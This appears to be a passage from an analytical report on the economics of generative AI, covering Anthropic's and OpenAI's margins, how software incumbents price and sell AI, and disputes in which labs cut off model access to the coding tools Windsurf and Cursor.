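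The payments are also spread over many years, with about $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. It could therefore survive a bad year or two, but it would then be paying the cloud companies with investors' money, much as it did in 2023.

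### What a 20 per cent fall in revenue would do

The second-quarter breakdown shows how sensitive Anthropic's margin is. Take the adjusted result, which leaves out pay in shares and non-cash donations. Of each $100 of revenue, $48 went on computing and $25 on other costs, and both stay the same if customers leave. The $8 of commission falls in line with sales. With revenue R, the margin is

adjusted margin = 1 − 73/R − 0.08

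At R = 100 this gives 19 per cent. If revenue falls by 20 per cent to $80, the margin drops to under 1 per cent:

$80 − $48 − $25 − $6.40 = $0.60

If Anthropic could also cut its computing costs by 20 per cent, it would keep $10.20, a margin of 13 per cent. Its contracts for computing power prevent that cut, so a bad quarter leaves it with no profit.

A 16 per cent fall in third-quarter revenue would have been enough to wipe out Anthropic's adjusted profit, whereas a quarter earlier it would have taken a 21 per cent fall. A 20 per cent fall in third-quarter revenue would have produced an adjusted loss of about 4 per cent.

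The effect of a fall in revenue also depends on its cause. If customers send fewer requests, the lab can use the idle chips to train its next model, which offsets part of the loss. If a price war cuts revenue by 20 per cent while use stays the same, the chips are just as busy and nothing offsets the loss.

### How much depends on a few customers

Decisions by very few customers could once have caused a fall of that size. In 2025 two customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. Anthropic did not name them, so any identification is speculation, but companies that make coding tools are obvious candidates given Anthropic's strength in programming.

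The business has since become less dependent on individual customers. No customer supplied more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest supplied about 25 per cent over the nine months and 21 per cent in the third quarter alone. Even so, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September supplied 74 per cent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Roughly 250 customers spent more than $10 million each.

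Anthropic may also have to give up some revenue. It estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss for the period. Strict enforcement would therefore noticeably affect its results, at least until it found other customers for the capacity.

### OpenAI's larger losses

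OpenAI has not filed public accounts, but investors and journalists have seen some of its figures. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up almost 50 per cent from the second quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The company thus grew about as fast as Anthropic, but its finances are much weaker:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
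|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Implied costs | $14.4 billion | $20.9 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. With that pay included, the loss would be about $13.5 billion. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, which makes its revenue look smaller next to Anthropic's, but that can't explain a difference in margins of this size.

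OpenAI's margin improved from −150 per cent in the second quarter, but each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs, so its loss grew by $800 million. At Anthropic, each extra dollar of revenue came with a little over 90 cents of extra adjusted costs. If OpenAI could hold its costs at the third quarter's level, its revenue would have to double for it to break even.

Part of the difference probably comes from the two companies' customers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing but still use computing power. OpenAI has begun to earn advertising revenue from some of them, at a run rate of $1 billion in August, but that is small next to its quarterly loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up more than half of total revenue. These figures don't show how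 much of the loss comes from free users and how much from research.

Cape Fear Advisors cites OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, about two thirds of which came from outside its operations. Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue that year.

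These figures vary in reliability. Auditors checked both companies' annual accounts for 2025, although OpenAI's became public only through a leak. Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited, but it published them in a filing it is legally responsible for. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from journalists' descriptions of investor documents. Each company defines its adjusted results in its own way, so the two margins are only roughly comparable.

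OpenAI's statements about future or annualised revenue deserve the most caution. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, so a rate of $50 billion by the end of September is believable for a company growing this quickly, but the $70 billion it had given investors would have required much faster growth.

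Google may keep money that Anthropic and OpenAI pay to suppliers, because it designs its own chips and runs its models in its own data centres. But it doesn't publish comparable accounts for its models. Gemini brings in revenue through the cloud business, office subscriptions and consumer products, and Google Cloud's profit also includes what it earns from renting capacity to Anthropic.

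## How established software firms turn AI into revenue

Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Workday, Adobe and Microsoft's Office business were selling business software long before generative AI. They can sell AI without training a frontier model because several labs will rent them one. They already have the customers, and their systems often hold the records that an AI agent needs to do useful work. It is an open question whether this gives them a large share of the profit. Economists have long studied how profit is divided when one company invents something and another owns the means to sell it.

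### Teece's theory of who profits from an invention

The standard theory of who profits from an invention comes from a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, argues that an inventor's profit depends partly on how easily others can copy the invention. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret, but anyone who reads about the simplex algorithm, a mathematical planning method, can use it. Profit also depends on who owns the complementary assets needed to turn the invention into sales, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. An inventor has time to build or hire these assets if copying is hard, but if it is easy, the inventor and imitators all need them at once, and the assets' owners can charge heavily for access.

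Teece's main example is the CT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed it in the late 1960s and shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, but it was far more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, and they needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. They could copy the scanner's essential features by studying it, and General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. EMI's failing scanner business drove it into a takeover in 1979.

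The case is an imperfect test of the theory because in 1977 the American government began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as EMI's rivals arrived.

The harder an asset is to replace, the more bargaining power its owner has. Generic assets, such as the ordinary machinery in a running-shoe factory, serve many products, and an inventor can hire them from many suppliers. Specialised assets involve one-way dependence between the asset and the innovation. Container shipping needed trucks more than trucks needed containers, because a truck can go back to carrying other loads at little cost. When the dependence is mutual, Teece calls the asset cospecialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops with special equipment, and that equipment was of little use without the engine.

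Suppose an invention and a sales network are worth $100 together and nothing apart. If there is one inventor and one network owner, they have to share the $100, and either might get the larger part. If ten networks can sell the invention, the inventor can make their owners compete for the deal and keep nearly all of the money. The owner of the only network can do the same if ten imitators can supply the invention.

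Teece adds that complementary assets don't matter much while companies are still trying out very different designs, because nobody knows which design will succeed. They become decisive after one design has won and competition has shifted to price.

### What software firms own

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's theory to generative AI. They found that patents give model developers little protection. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most language models, in a freely available paper in 2017. Secrecy and practical know-how protect the pioneers better, but this protection weakens as engineers change jobs. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected complementary assets to determine who profits, and predicted that a few large technology companies would control the models while newcomers would mostly build applications.

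This is less helpful to Salesforce or SAP than it sounds, because the six assets the paper lists all help a company supply a model: computing power, the capacity to serve models, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data and user feedback. None is a customer database or an office workflow. Azoulay and colleagues also allow that the decisive assets may not be visible yet, and that companies founded later could own them. Their historical examples are more encouraging for incumbents. For example, brands and distribution have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant in synthetic insulin more than two decades after the patents on their formulations expired.

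Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, deal more directly with business software. They discuss vertical AI firms, which sell AI products for one field such as law or accounting. They classify computing power as generic because anyone can rent it, and private data about a field as specialised because a model might work with other data instead. The cospecialised assets, in their view, are those that make somebody answerable for the result, such as a professional's signature, a regulated procedure, a trail of evidence, and a trusted system of record, which is the database a company treats as authoritative.

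When an employee asks an AI agent to correct a mistake in her pay, any leading model can read the request and work out the right amount. The agent also needs her contract and hours, permission to see them, the rule about who approves a correction, a way to change the payroll record, and a log for the auditors. The company whose software already runs the employer's payroll has all of this. A startup with an equally good model has to connect to that software or persuade the employer to move its records.

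Established software firms keep customers more through the system built around the records than through the records themselves. The customer usually owns the data and can copy them elsewhere, but rebuilding the permissions, approval steps and connections to other programs takes much longer. A new supplier also has to pass the customer's security and legal checks, which the incumbent passed years ago. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) lists similar advantages, including private data, automation of whole workflows and auditable controls.

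Distribution seems to matter less for AI than it did for older software. Incumbents have large sales teams and existing contracts, but employees often adopt AI tools before anyone in purchasing hears of them. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of spending on AI applications in 2025 began with individual users, compared with 7 per cent for traditional software. The coding tool Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before its maker hired anyone to sell it to large companies.

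Hydari and Muzaffar support their argument with theory and examples rather than data, and they accept that accountability can shift. Lawyers now use software to sort documents in large cases, and automated advisers manage investments under the same legal duties as human advisers. An incumbent could therefore lose its advantage in a task once the results become standard and customers can check them statistically.

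### How incumbents charge for AI

Incumbents have four main ways to charge for AI, and many firms mix them:

- **Bundling:** The firm adds AI to an existing plan and may raise the price for everyone. Google did this in January 2025, when it included Gemini in its business office subscriptions.
- **Dearer seats:** A seat is a licence for one employee. Microsoft launched its Copilot for Office in November 2023 at $30 per user per month, on top of the ordinary subscription.
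- **Usage fees:** The customer pays for each token, action or conversation. Salesforce introduced Agentforce, its agent product, in 2024 at $2 per conversation.
- **Payment per result:** The customer pays only when the AI succeeds. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each enquiry that its agent resolves.

Bundling makes an incumbent's AI revenue hard to measure. If a company moves a customer from a $100 seat to a $120 seat with AI, it could report either $20 or $120 of AI revenue. The larger figure looks better to investors, but only $20 is new. Revenue from AI products sold separately is easier to measure, and it has been modest. Tully and colleagues estimated that agent platforms such as Agentforce, Writer and Glean took in a combined $750 million or so in 2025. Salesforce, which sells Agentforce, has revenue of roughly $40 billion a year, so agents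 must have been a very small part of its business.

The older seat model was extremely profitable because serving an active user cost little more than serving an idle one. AI changes this. An agent that takes 100 steps and rereads 50,000 tokens of notes at each step processes 5 million tokens. At the average price of closed models that 岳 reports, $0.70 per million tokens, the task costs $3.50. Suppose a software firm charges $30 a month for an AI seat and spends $3 on hosting and support. Its monthly profit on the seat is

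profit = $30 − $3 − $3.50 × number of agent tasks

| Agent tasks a month | Model cost | Profit per seat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $27.00 | 90% |
| 2 | $7.00 | $20.00 | 67% |
| 5 | $17.50 | $9.50 | 32% |
| 8 | $28.00 | −$1.00 | −3% |
| 20 | $70.00 | −$43.00 | −143% |

The firm makes most of its money from people who hardly use the product. If four users in five run one task a month and the fifth runs twenty, the average is 4.8 tasks, and the firm keeps $10.20 per seat, a margin of 34 per cent. If everyone then doubles their use, the firm loses $6.60 per seat. Agents make such growth quite likely because they can keep working after employees stop for the day. Menlo Ventures reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter has grown 37-fold since February 2026, while traffic from people has grown fivefold.

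A firm can limit its losses by capping use or choosing cheaper models. At $0.13 per million tokens, the average for open-weight models, the same task costs 65 cents and the seat stays profitable for up to 41 tasks. An incumbent that controls the product can send routine work to a cheaper model without the user having to change anything. This gives it some bargaining power over the labs, though competitors can do the same and may pass the savings on to customers.

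Usage fees solve the problem of heavy users, because at $5 per task the firm earns $1.50 on each task, however many the customer runs. But the customer then bears the risk of an unexpectedly large bill. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), the average company in Menlo's survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI, and the median company about 1.2 times. A buyer who has overspent like this may prefer a fixed price even if it costs more on average.

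Payment per result puts the risk of failure on the seller. If the firm charges $7 for a successful task and succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, then

profit per attempt = $7 × s − $3.50

At a success rate of 70 per cent, the software firm earns $1.40 per attempt, and at 50 per cent it earns nothing. If a better model that costs the same raises the rate to 90 per cent, profit doubles to $2.80. The firm benefits from the lab's improvement at least until a rival with access to the same model charges less. Charging per success works best when both sides can agree on what success means, which is easier for a billing enquiry than for a marketing plan.

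### Where incumbents lead and where they don't

Incumbents' share of companies' spending on AI applications varies greatly by department. Menlo estimates that in 2026 they have 91 per cent in IT, 88 per cent in data science and 68 per cent in human resources, but only 4 per cent in coding. SaaStr credits the IT share to ServiceNow alone and the human resources share to Workday, but Menlo gives both figures for incumbents as a group.

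The percentages hide how much these markets differ in size:

| Department | AI application spending, 2026 | Growth in a year | Incumbents' share | Incumbents' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7-fold | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| IT | $1.6 billion | 2.3-fold | 91% | $1.5 billion |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | 2.5-fold | 68% | $0.6 billion |

The last column is calculated from the others. Incumbents' 4 per cent share of the coding market is worth almost as much as their 91 per cent share of the IT market, because the coding market is much larger.

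The overall market for AI applications grew about fourfold, from $19 billion to $77.3 billion, so incumbents are strongest in markets growing more slowly than the rest. They can gain share in IT and human resources and still lose share of the total. AI-native firms had already overtaken them in 2025, when Tully and colleagues put startups at 63 per cent of application revenue, up from 36 per cent in 2024.

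Menlo's figures for 2026 allow a rough update. AI-native firms, including the labs, received $32.6 billion in coding. Chatbots and assistants brought in $25 billion, and Menlo puts the assistants that don't belong to labs at $9.5 billion. If those two figures cover the same kind of product, the labs received the remaining $15.5 billion. AI-native firms would then have received $48.1 billion, or 62 per cent of application spending, even if incumbents took all the rest. Incumbents certainly took less than that, since startups also sell in other categories. SaaStr names Sierra and Decagon as the leaders in customer service, a $2.7 billion market, and Clay and Monaco as the leaders in sales.

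Menlo's 2025 figures probably understate the incumbents' position because they leave out AI features inside existing software, which is where an incumbent that bundles AI would earn its money. Okta, which manages employees' logins, studied four years of records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that AI-native startups were growing fast but incumbents with AI features still held most of the enterprise market. However, logins measure use rather than spending, and someone who opens an office program may never use the AI in it. Menlo's and Okta's findings can both be right if many employees have AI from an incumbent and fewer use expensive tools from newer firms.

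Teece's theory explains a good part of the pattern. An IT agent that resets a password or grants access to a server needs the company's list of employees and devices, the approval rules and a record of each change. The incumbent's system already holds much of this. A coding agent needs fewer such assets. Source code is stored in text files that any tool can open, and the agent can check much of its own work by running tests. Programmers can also try a new tool without moving the company's data.

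Microsoft had good assets in coding, since it owns GitHub, where many programmers store their work, and its GitHub Copilot was first on the market. Cursor still gained ground, which Tully and colleagues attribute to better features and faster releases. Cursor also let programmers use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out, while Copilot's users had to wait for Microsoft to choose its partners. This fits Teece's point about timing, since the best design for a coding tool was still changing and speed mattered more than distribution. The model labs have since taken most of this market with their own coding agents.

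The theory fits sales and finance less well. Startups received 78 per cent of AI spending in sales in 2025, even though Salesforce holds many companies' customer records. Tully and colleagues explain that the startups concentrated on research and personalised messages, which draw mostly on websites, social media and email outside Salesforce's database, so owning the records helped Salesforce little.

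In finance and operations, startups had a 91 per cent share, even though accounting depends heavily on trusted records and compliance. Tully and colleagues suggest that the demand for accuracy slowed incumbents such as Intuit, and that startups won smaller customers who were willing to use a newer product. Compliance can therefore hold an incumbent back as well as protect it. The sums were still small, so the startups' share could change as larger companies start to buy.

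### How agents could take revenue away

Established software firms mostly charge per user, and AI agents may reduce the number of users. If a company pays $100 a month for software for each of its 100 customer-service employees, its monthly bill is $10,000. If agents let it cut 40 of these jobs, the bill falls to $6,000, and the software firm must earn $4,000 a month from agents to make up the difference. That is 2 per cent of the $200,000 the company would save in monthly wages if each job costs $5,000. A software firm that sells the agents itself could therefore earn far more than before, but it would lose 40 per cent of its revenue from this customer if a competitor sold them instead.

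SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, says his company now has three employees and more than 20 agents, and that it paid for the agents by not replacing people who left. He also reports that software priced per employee slowed in 2026, particularly in sales, marketing and collaboration. SaaStr is a small media company and hardly typical. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in some part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at about 22 per cent. Large companies are valuable customers for software incumbents, so their growing use of agents is the incumbents' best opportunity and also their greatest risk.

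Agents may also bypass the software's own screens. An employee could ask a general agent to update a sales forecast, and the agent would fetch and change the records through an API without the employee ever opening the sales program. Hydari and Muzaffar describe three ways the agent's owner could then gain at the software firm's expense. It could build its own version of the tool, change which tools its agent tries first, or learn from the requests which features people use most and where the tool fails.

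Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents connect to outside tools in a common format, don't prevent any of this. They make it easier to move a connection from one agent to another, but the agent's owner still decides which tools it uses. *Up the Stack* makes the related argument that the labs' most likely route to lasting profit is to move into customers' operations and make leaving expensive. If the labs succeed, an incumbent might keep its database but lose most of the higher-priced work done with it.

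The incumbent has some defences, such as charging agents for access to its system or limiting what they may change. Customers also have a reason to keep their business rules inside the software. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the future work a company creates when it puts those rules into prompts. If 40 prompts tell agents to seek approval for purchases above $5,000 and the company lowers the limit to $3,000, somebody has to find and change all 40, then check that the agents follow the new rule. In a purchasing system, the limit might be a single setting.

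The third threat is that coding agents make software cheap enough for customers to build their own. So far, companies have shifted towards buying their AI applications. Tully and colleagues found that they bought 76 per cent of them in 2025, up from 53 per cent in 2024, and built the rest. That survey concerned AI products rather than ordinary business software, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Menlo's more relevant 2026 survey found little evidence that companies were replacing their main systems for customer, employee and financial records with AI, according to SaaStr.

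A customer's credible threat to build its own software can still lower prices. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a program that it could build and maintain itself for $300,000 a year. If the supplier's reliability and support are worth an extra $400,000 a year to the company, the supplier can charge no more than $700,000. The company could therefore get a 30 per cent discount without writing any code. Such discounts would reduce incumbents' revenue but would not show up in a survey of which systems companies had replaced.

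### The fall in software shares

Investors took these threats seriously in early 2026. An index of 153 listed enterprise software companies had fallen by 23.8 per cent by 10 April, according to the Chinese business news outlet 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026). The index gives each company equal weight regardless of size, so it describes the typical software company better than the value of the whole industry. Menlo calls the sell-off by its popular name, the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which companies rent over the internet.

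A standard formula shows what a fall of that size could mean. If a company's profit grows at a constant rate g and investors want a return of r, its shares are worth

value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

With r at 10 per cent and g at 5 per cent, the company is worth 20 times its profit. If investors lower their forecast of growth to 3.4 per cent, the multiple falls to about 15, a drop of 24 per cent. The shares can fall this far even if investors expect the company to survive AI, as long as they also expect a small, permanent slowdown in its growth. If growth slowed for only one year, leaving next year's profit 2 per cent lower, and then returned to normal, the shares would lose only about 2 per cent.

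Whether the sell-off was justified therefore depends on how long AI slows these companies down. Menlo estimates that AI reduced the growth of business software from about 13 per cent to 11 per cent in 2026. If a two-point reduction lasted forever, the formula gives a justified fall of 29 per cent, more than the index lost. If the slowdown was limited to 2026, investors overreacted. Interest rates and other factors can also move share prices, so the index alone isn't enough to work out how much of the drop came from AI.

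钛媒体 describes the year as a roller coaster of expectations and argues that AI won't destroy the software business. Growth of 11 per cent is far from collapse. Microsoft's profit has kept rising too, but its cloud division earns money from AI whoever sells the applications, so its profit is weak evidence of how companies that charge per seat are doing.

### Does AI money come out of software budgets?

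The most direct evidence on displacement comes from asking buyers where they found the money. Menlo's respondents said that 55 per cent of their additional AI spending came from new budgets and 22 per cent from software budgets. Most of the remaining 23 per cent or so came from labour and other budgets. SaaStr reports that Menlo divides the software portion further, and puts the part that went to AI-native firms at $12.6 billion. Since that was 9 per cent of the total, the other amounts follow:

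| Source of additional AI spending | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New budgets | 55% | $77 billion |
| Labour and other budgets | 23% | $32 billion |
| Software budgets, kept by incumbents | 13% | $18 billion |
| Software budgets, moved to AI-native firms | 9% | $12.6 billion |

On these figures, incumbents kept nearly 60 per cent of the software money that went into AI. But the $18 billion came from customers who converted existing licences into AI products, so much of it may be revenue the incumbents already had. These conversions increase sales only to the extent that the AI version costs more, and increase profit only if the extra charge covers the cost of the tokens.

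The $12.6 billion is a real loss, but a small one for an industry with sales of more than $600 billion. It equals about 2 per cent of those sales, the same as the slowdown that Menlo attributes to AI, so the two estimates are probably not independent. Menlo may well have calculated the slowdown from the survey's answers about budgets, in which case the slowdown isn't separate evidence that those answers are right.

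The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* is gloomier about the incumbents' position. It reports that AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra accounted for 8 per cent of spending by customers of Zip, whose software manages companies' purchases. That is a lot for providers that mostly had little revenue three years ago, and purchase records are more reliable than managers' memories of what they spent.

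The 8 per cent doesn't show that software firms lost sales to AI. If a company spends $100 on software and adds $8.70 of AI without cancelling anything, AI makes up 8 per cent of its total and the software firms lose nothing. If the company instead keeps its budget at $100 and moves $8 from software to AI, the percentage is the same, but the software firms lose 8 per cent of their sales. Telling the two cases apart would require following the same customers' software spending over time.

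Menlo's survey addresses that question directly but less reliably, because its 55 per cent figure depends on what managers call a new budget. A finance office might give a department an extra $1 million for AI by postponing a software upgrade elsewhere. The department's manager would honestly describe the money as new, but a software firm would have lost a sale it expected. Incumbents can therefore lose growth even when no customer cancels a contract.

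The dollar amounts are also less certain than they look, because they depend on Menlo's market model as well as its survey. Heavy buyers also skew the averages. According to THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026), respondents' average AI spending rose to 4.7 times its level a year earlier, while the median rose to 2.2 times. A company that spends many times more on AI than it did the year before is unlikely to find all the money in its software budget, so the largest buyers probably raise the share of AI spending that comes from new money. A typical company has a smaller AI bill, and a larger part of it could come from existing software contracts.

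## When model labs sell applications themselves

Both established software firms and startups may have to compete with the labs that supply their models. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own, Claude Code. OpenAI does the same with Codex. A lab that sells finished products can earn more from each customer, but it may drive away the companies that build on its models. This risk was large for Anthropic in 2025, when two customers supplied almost a quarter of its revenue.

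### Why one firm can earn more than two

Suppose that one lab supplies one application firm, and that customers buy Q units of the product at price P:

Q = 100 − P

Each unit costs the lab 20 to supply, and the application firm has no costs except what it pays the lab. If the lab charges w for access, the application firm earns (P − w) × (100 − P), which is largest when the price is halfway between w and 100:

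P = (100 + w) ÷ 2

It then sells (100 − w) ÷ 2 units. The lab can predict this, so it sets w at 60, which maximises its own profit of (w − 20) × (100 − w) ÷ 2. A single firm that made both the model and the application would instead maximise (P − 20) × (100 − P).

| | Separate firms | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price of model access | 60 | – |
| Price to customers | 80 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
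| Lab's profit | 800 | – |
| Application firm's profit | 400 | – |
| Total profit | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Customers' gain | 200 | 800 |

Economists call this double marginalisation. When the separate application firm raises its price and loses a sale, the lab loses 40 as well, but the application firm has no reason to take that into account. A combined firm bears both losses, so it charges less, and both the owners and the customers are better off.

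The gain depends on both firms having some power over price. If many identical application firms competed until they made no profit, they would resell access at 60, and the lab would earn the whole 1,600 without making an application. If many labs competed and sold access at cost, the application firm would charge 60 and earn the 1,600. A lab therefore has the most to gain from selling its own application where existing applications have large margins.

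The two firms could also solve the problem with a contract in which the lab sells access at its cost of 20 and adds a fixed fee of 1,000. The application firm would then charge 60, earn 1,600 and keep 600 after the fee, so both would do better than before. Discounts in return for a minimum spend work partly the same way. But a fixed fee that suits a large firm could keep a startup out of the market, as Peterson notes in discussing work by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton.

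Selling applications also helps a lab keep users and learn more about how people use its models' answers. An application firm can move its users to a rival's model without their noticing, whereas users of Claude Code stay with Claude.

### Squeezing a customer

Suppose the lab now sells its own application at 60 and still charges other firms 60 for access. A rival that matches the price spends all its revenue on access and has nothing left to pay its staff. The rival can fail even if it is as efficient as the lab's application, because that application could not make a profit either if it had to pay 60 for access.

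In this example the lab doesn't gain from driving out the rival, because it earns 40 on every unit, whoever sells it. If the rival attracts customers that the lab's own product would not, the lab loses money by driving it out. If the lab still wants the rival gone, it may be because it expects the rival to switch to another model or start training its own.

Subscriptions can produce a similar squeeze. Labs sell their coding agents for a flat monthly price as well as by the token, and a heavy user can get far more from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API. A programmer who runs five agents for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, uses 800 one-hour sessions. At 58 cents a session, the figure from Anthropic's list-price example, her usage costs $464. A rival company that buys access at list price and charges her $200 a month loses $264. A lab that charges the same $200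 and has running costs of 40 per cent of the list price spends $186 on her and makes $14.

The rival could charge by use instead, but then the customers who need the tool most would pay more than twice what the lab charges. The lab can't offer unlimited use either. In summer 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude Code subscriptions because a small number of people were using far more than they paid for.

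Comparing subscriptions with list prices exaggerates the squeeze, since large application firms negotiate discounts and most subscribers don't run five agents all day.

### How the labs took over the coding market

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, took the early lead among AI coding tools. It used an OpenAI model to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. Cursor then gained ground with a code editor designed around AI, in which users could choose among models from several labs. This put Cursor in a good position as long as the labs competed to supply it with models.

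Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that can read a project's files, change them and run the tests. Menlo Ventures dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 made it practical to let an agent work on a long task unsupervised. Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled the following week. It overtook traffic from people in early February 2026, after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

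*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports Menlo's estimates of how companies' spending on coding tools was split between the two labs' products and other tools. The 2025 figure for other tools is calculated from their growth rate.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | about $1 billion | $24.0 billion | about 24-fold |
| All other coding tools | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 2.9-fold |
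| The two labs' share | about 22% | 70% | |

The independent tools kept growing alongside the labs, as Menlo emphasises, but more slowly than the overall market for AI applications, which grew about fourfold. Incumbents, including Microsoft with Copilot, were left with 4 per cent of coding. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and uses annualised figures for 2026, but neither is likely to explain a change from 22 to 70 per cent.

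The labs probably gained an advantage because the product changed. A good editor matters a great deal when a programmer accepts or rejects a few lines at a time. But an agent that works for an hour and returns a finished change leaves the programmer spending less time in the editor, and the result depends more on the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its notes. A lab can train the model and design the harness together. Prices may also have helped, but no public data separates the two effects.

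Cursor can no longer easily be counted among the independents. SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. In April it announced that it had the right to buy Cursor, or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). In June it signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August, and SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

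Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million of revenue between 14 August and the end of September, according to a company filing reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). At that rate, a full year's revenue would be about $4.6 billion, nearly half of the $10.1 billion that Menlo attributes to tools other than Claude Code and Codex. If Cursor counts as a lab's product, the labs' share of the coding market rises from 70 to about 84 per cent. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because SpaceX's revenue includes payments from individual programmers, whom a survey of companies could miss.

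Cursor's shareholders nevertheless received SpaceX shares worth about 13 times Cursor's annualised revenue. The owners of an application firm can therefore profit greatly even when the firm does not stay independent.

### Windsurf, Cursor and the risk of losing access

A lab can also refuse to sell its models to an application company. In June 2025 Anthropic cut almost all of its direct supply of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that this was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports.

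Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. That could explain why Anthropic had to ration access, but not why it restricted Windsurf in particular, which was willing to pay for the capacity. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin also competed with Claude Code, but The American Bazaar reports that they seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 when it came out, while Windsurf did not. Anthropic evidently objected more to a rival lab owning Windsurf than to Windsurf competing with Claude Code.

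Windsurf's users could still use Claude by entering their own API key, and Anthropic then billed them directly. Windsurf also cut its charge for Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to keep its users. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

Cursor had a similar dispute after SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk's takeover, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms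 on distillation.

OpenAI gave about eleven weeks' notice of the Cursor cutoff, the longest the contract allowed. When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and then dropped the cutoff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that, under an agreement announced on 2 December, Grok Build offers the whole GPT-6 family, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models' output.

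The settlement partly supports OpenAI's explanation. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken a competitor to Codex, better protection against copying would not have changed its decision. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to resume supply. Grok Build's terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Many of its users would therefore have switched to another lab's models. Refusing to supply an application firm hurts it most when the lab's model has no close substitute, and the lab may lose more than the firm if there is one.

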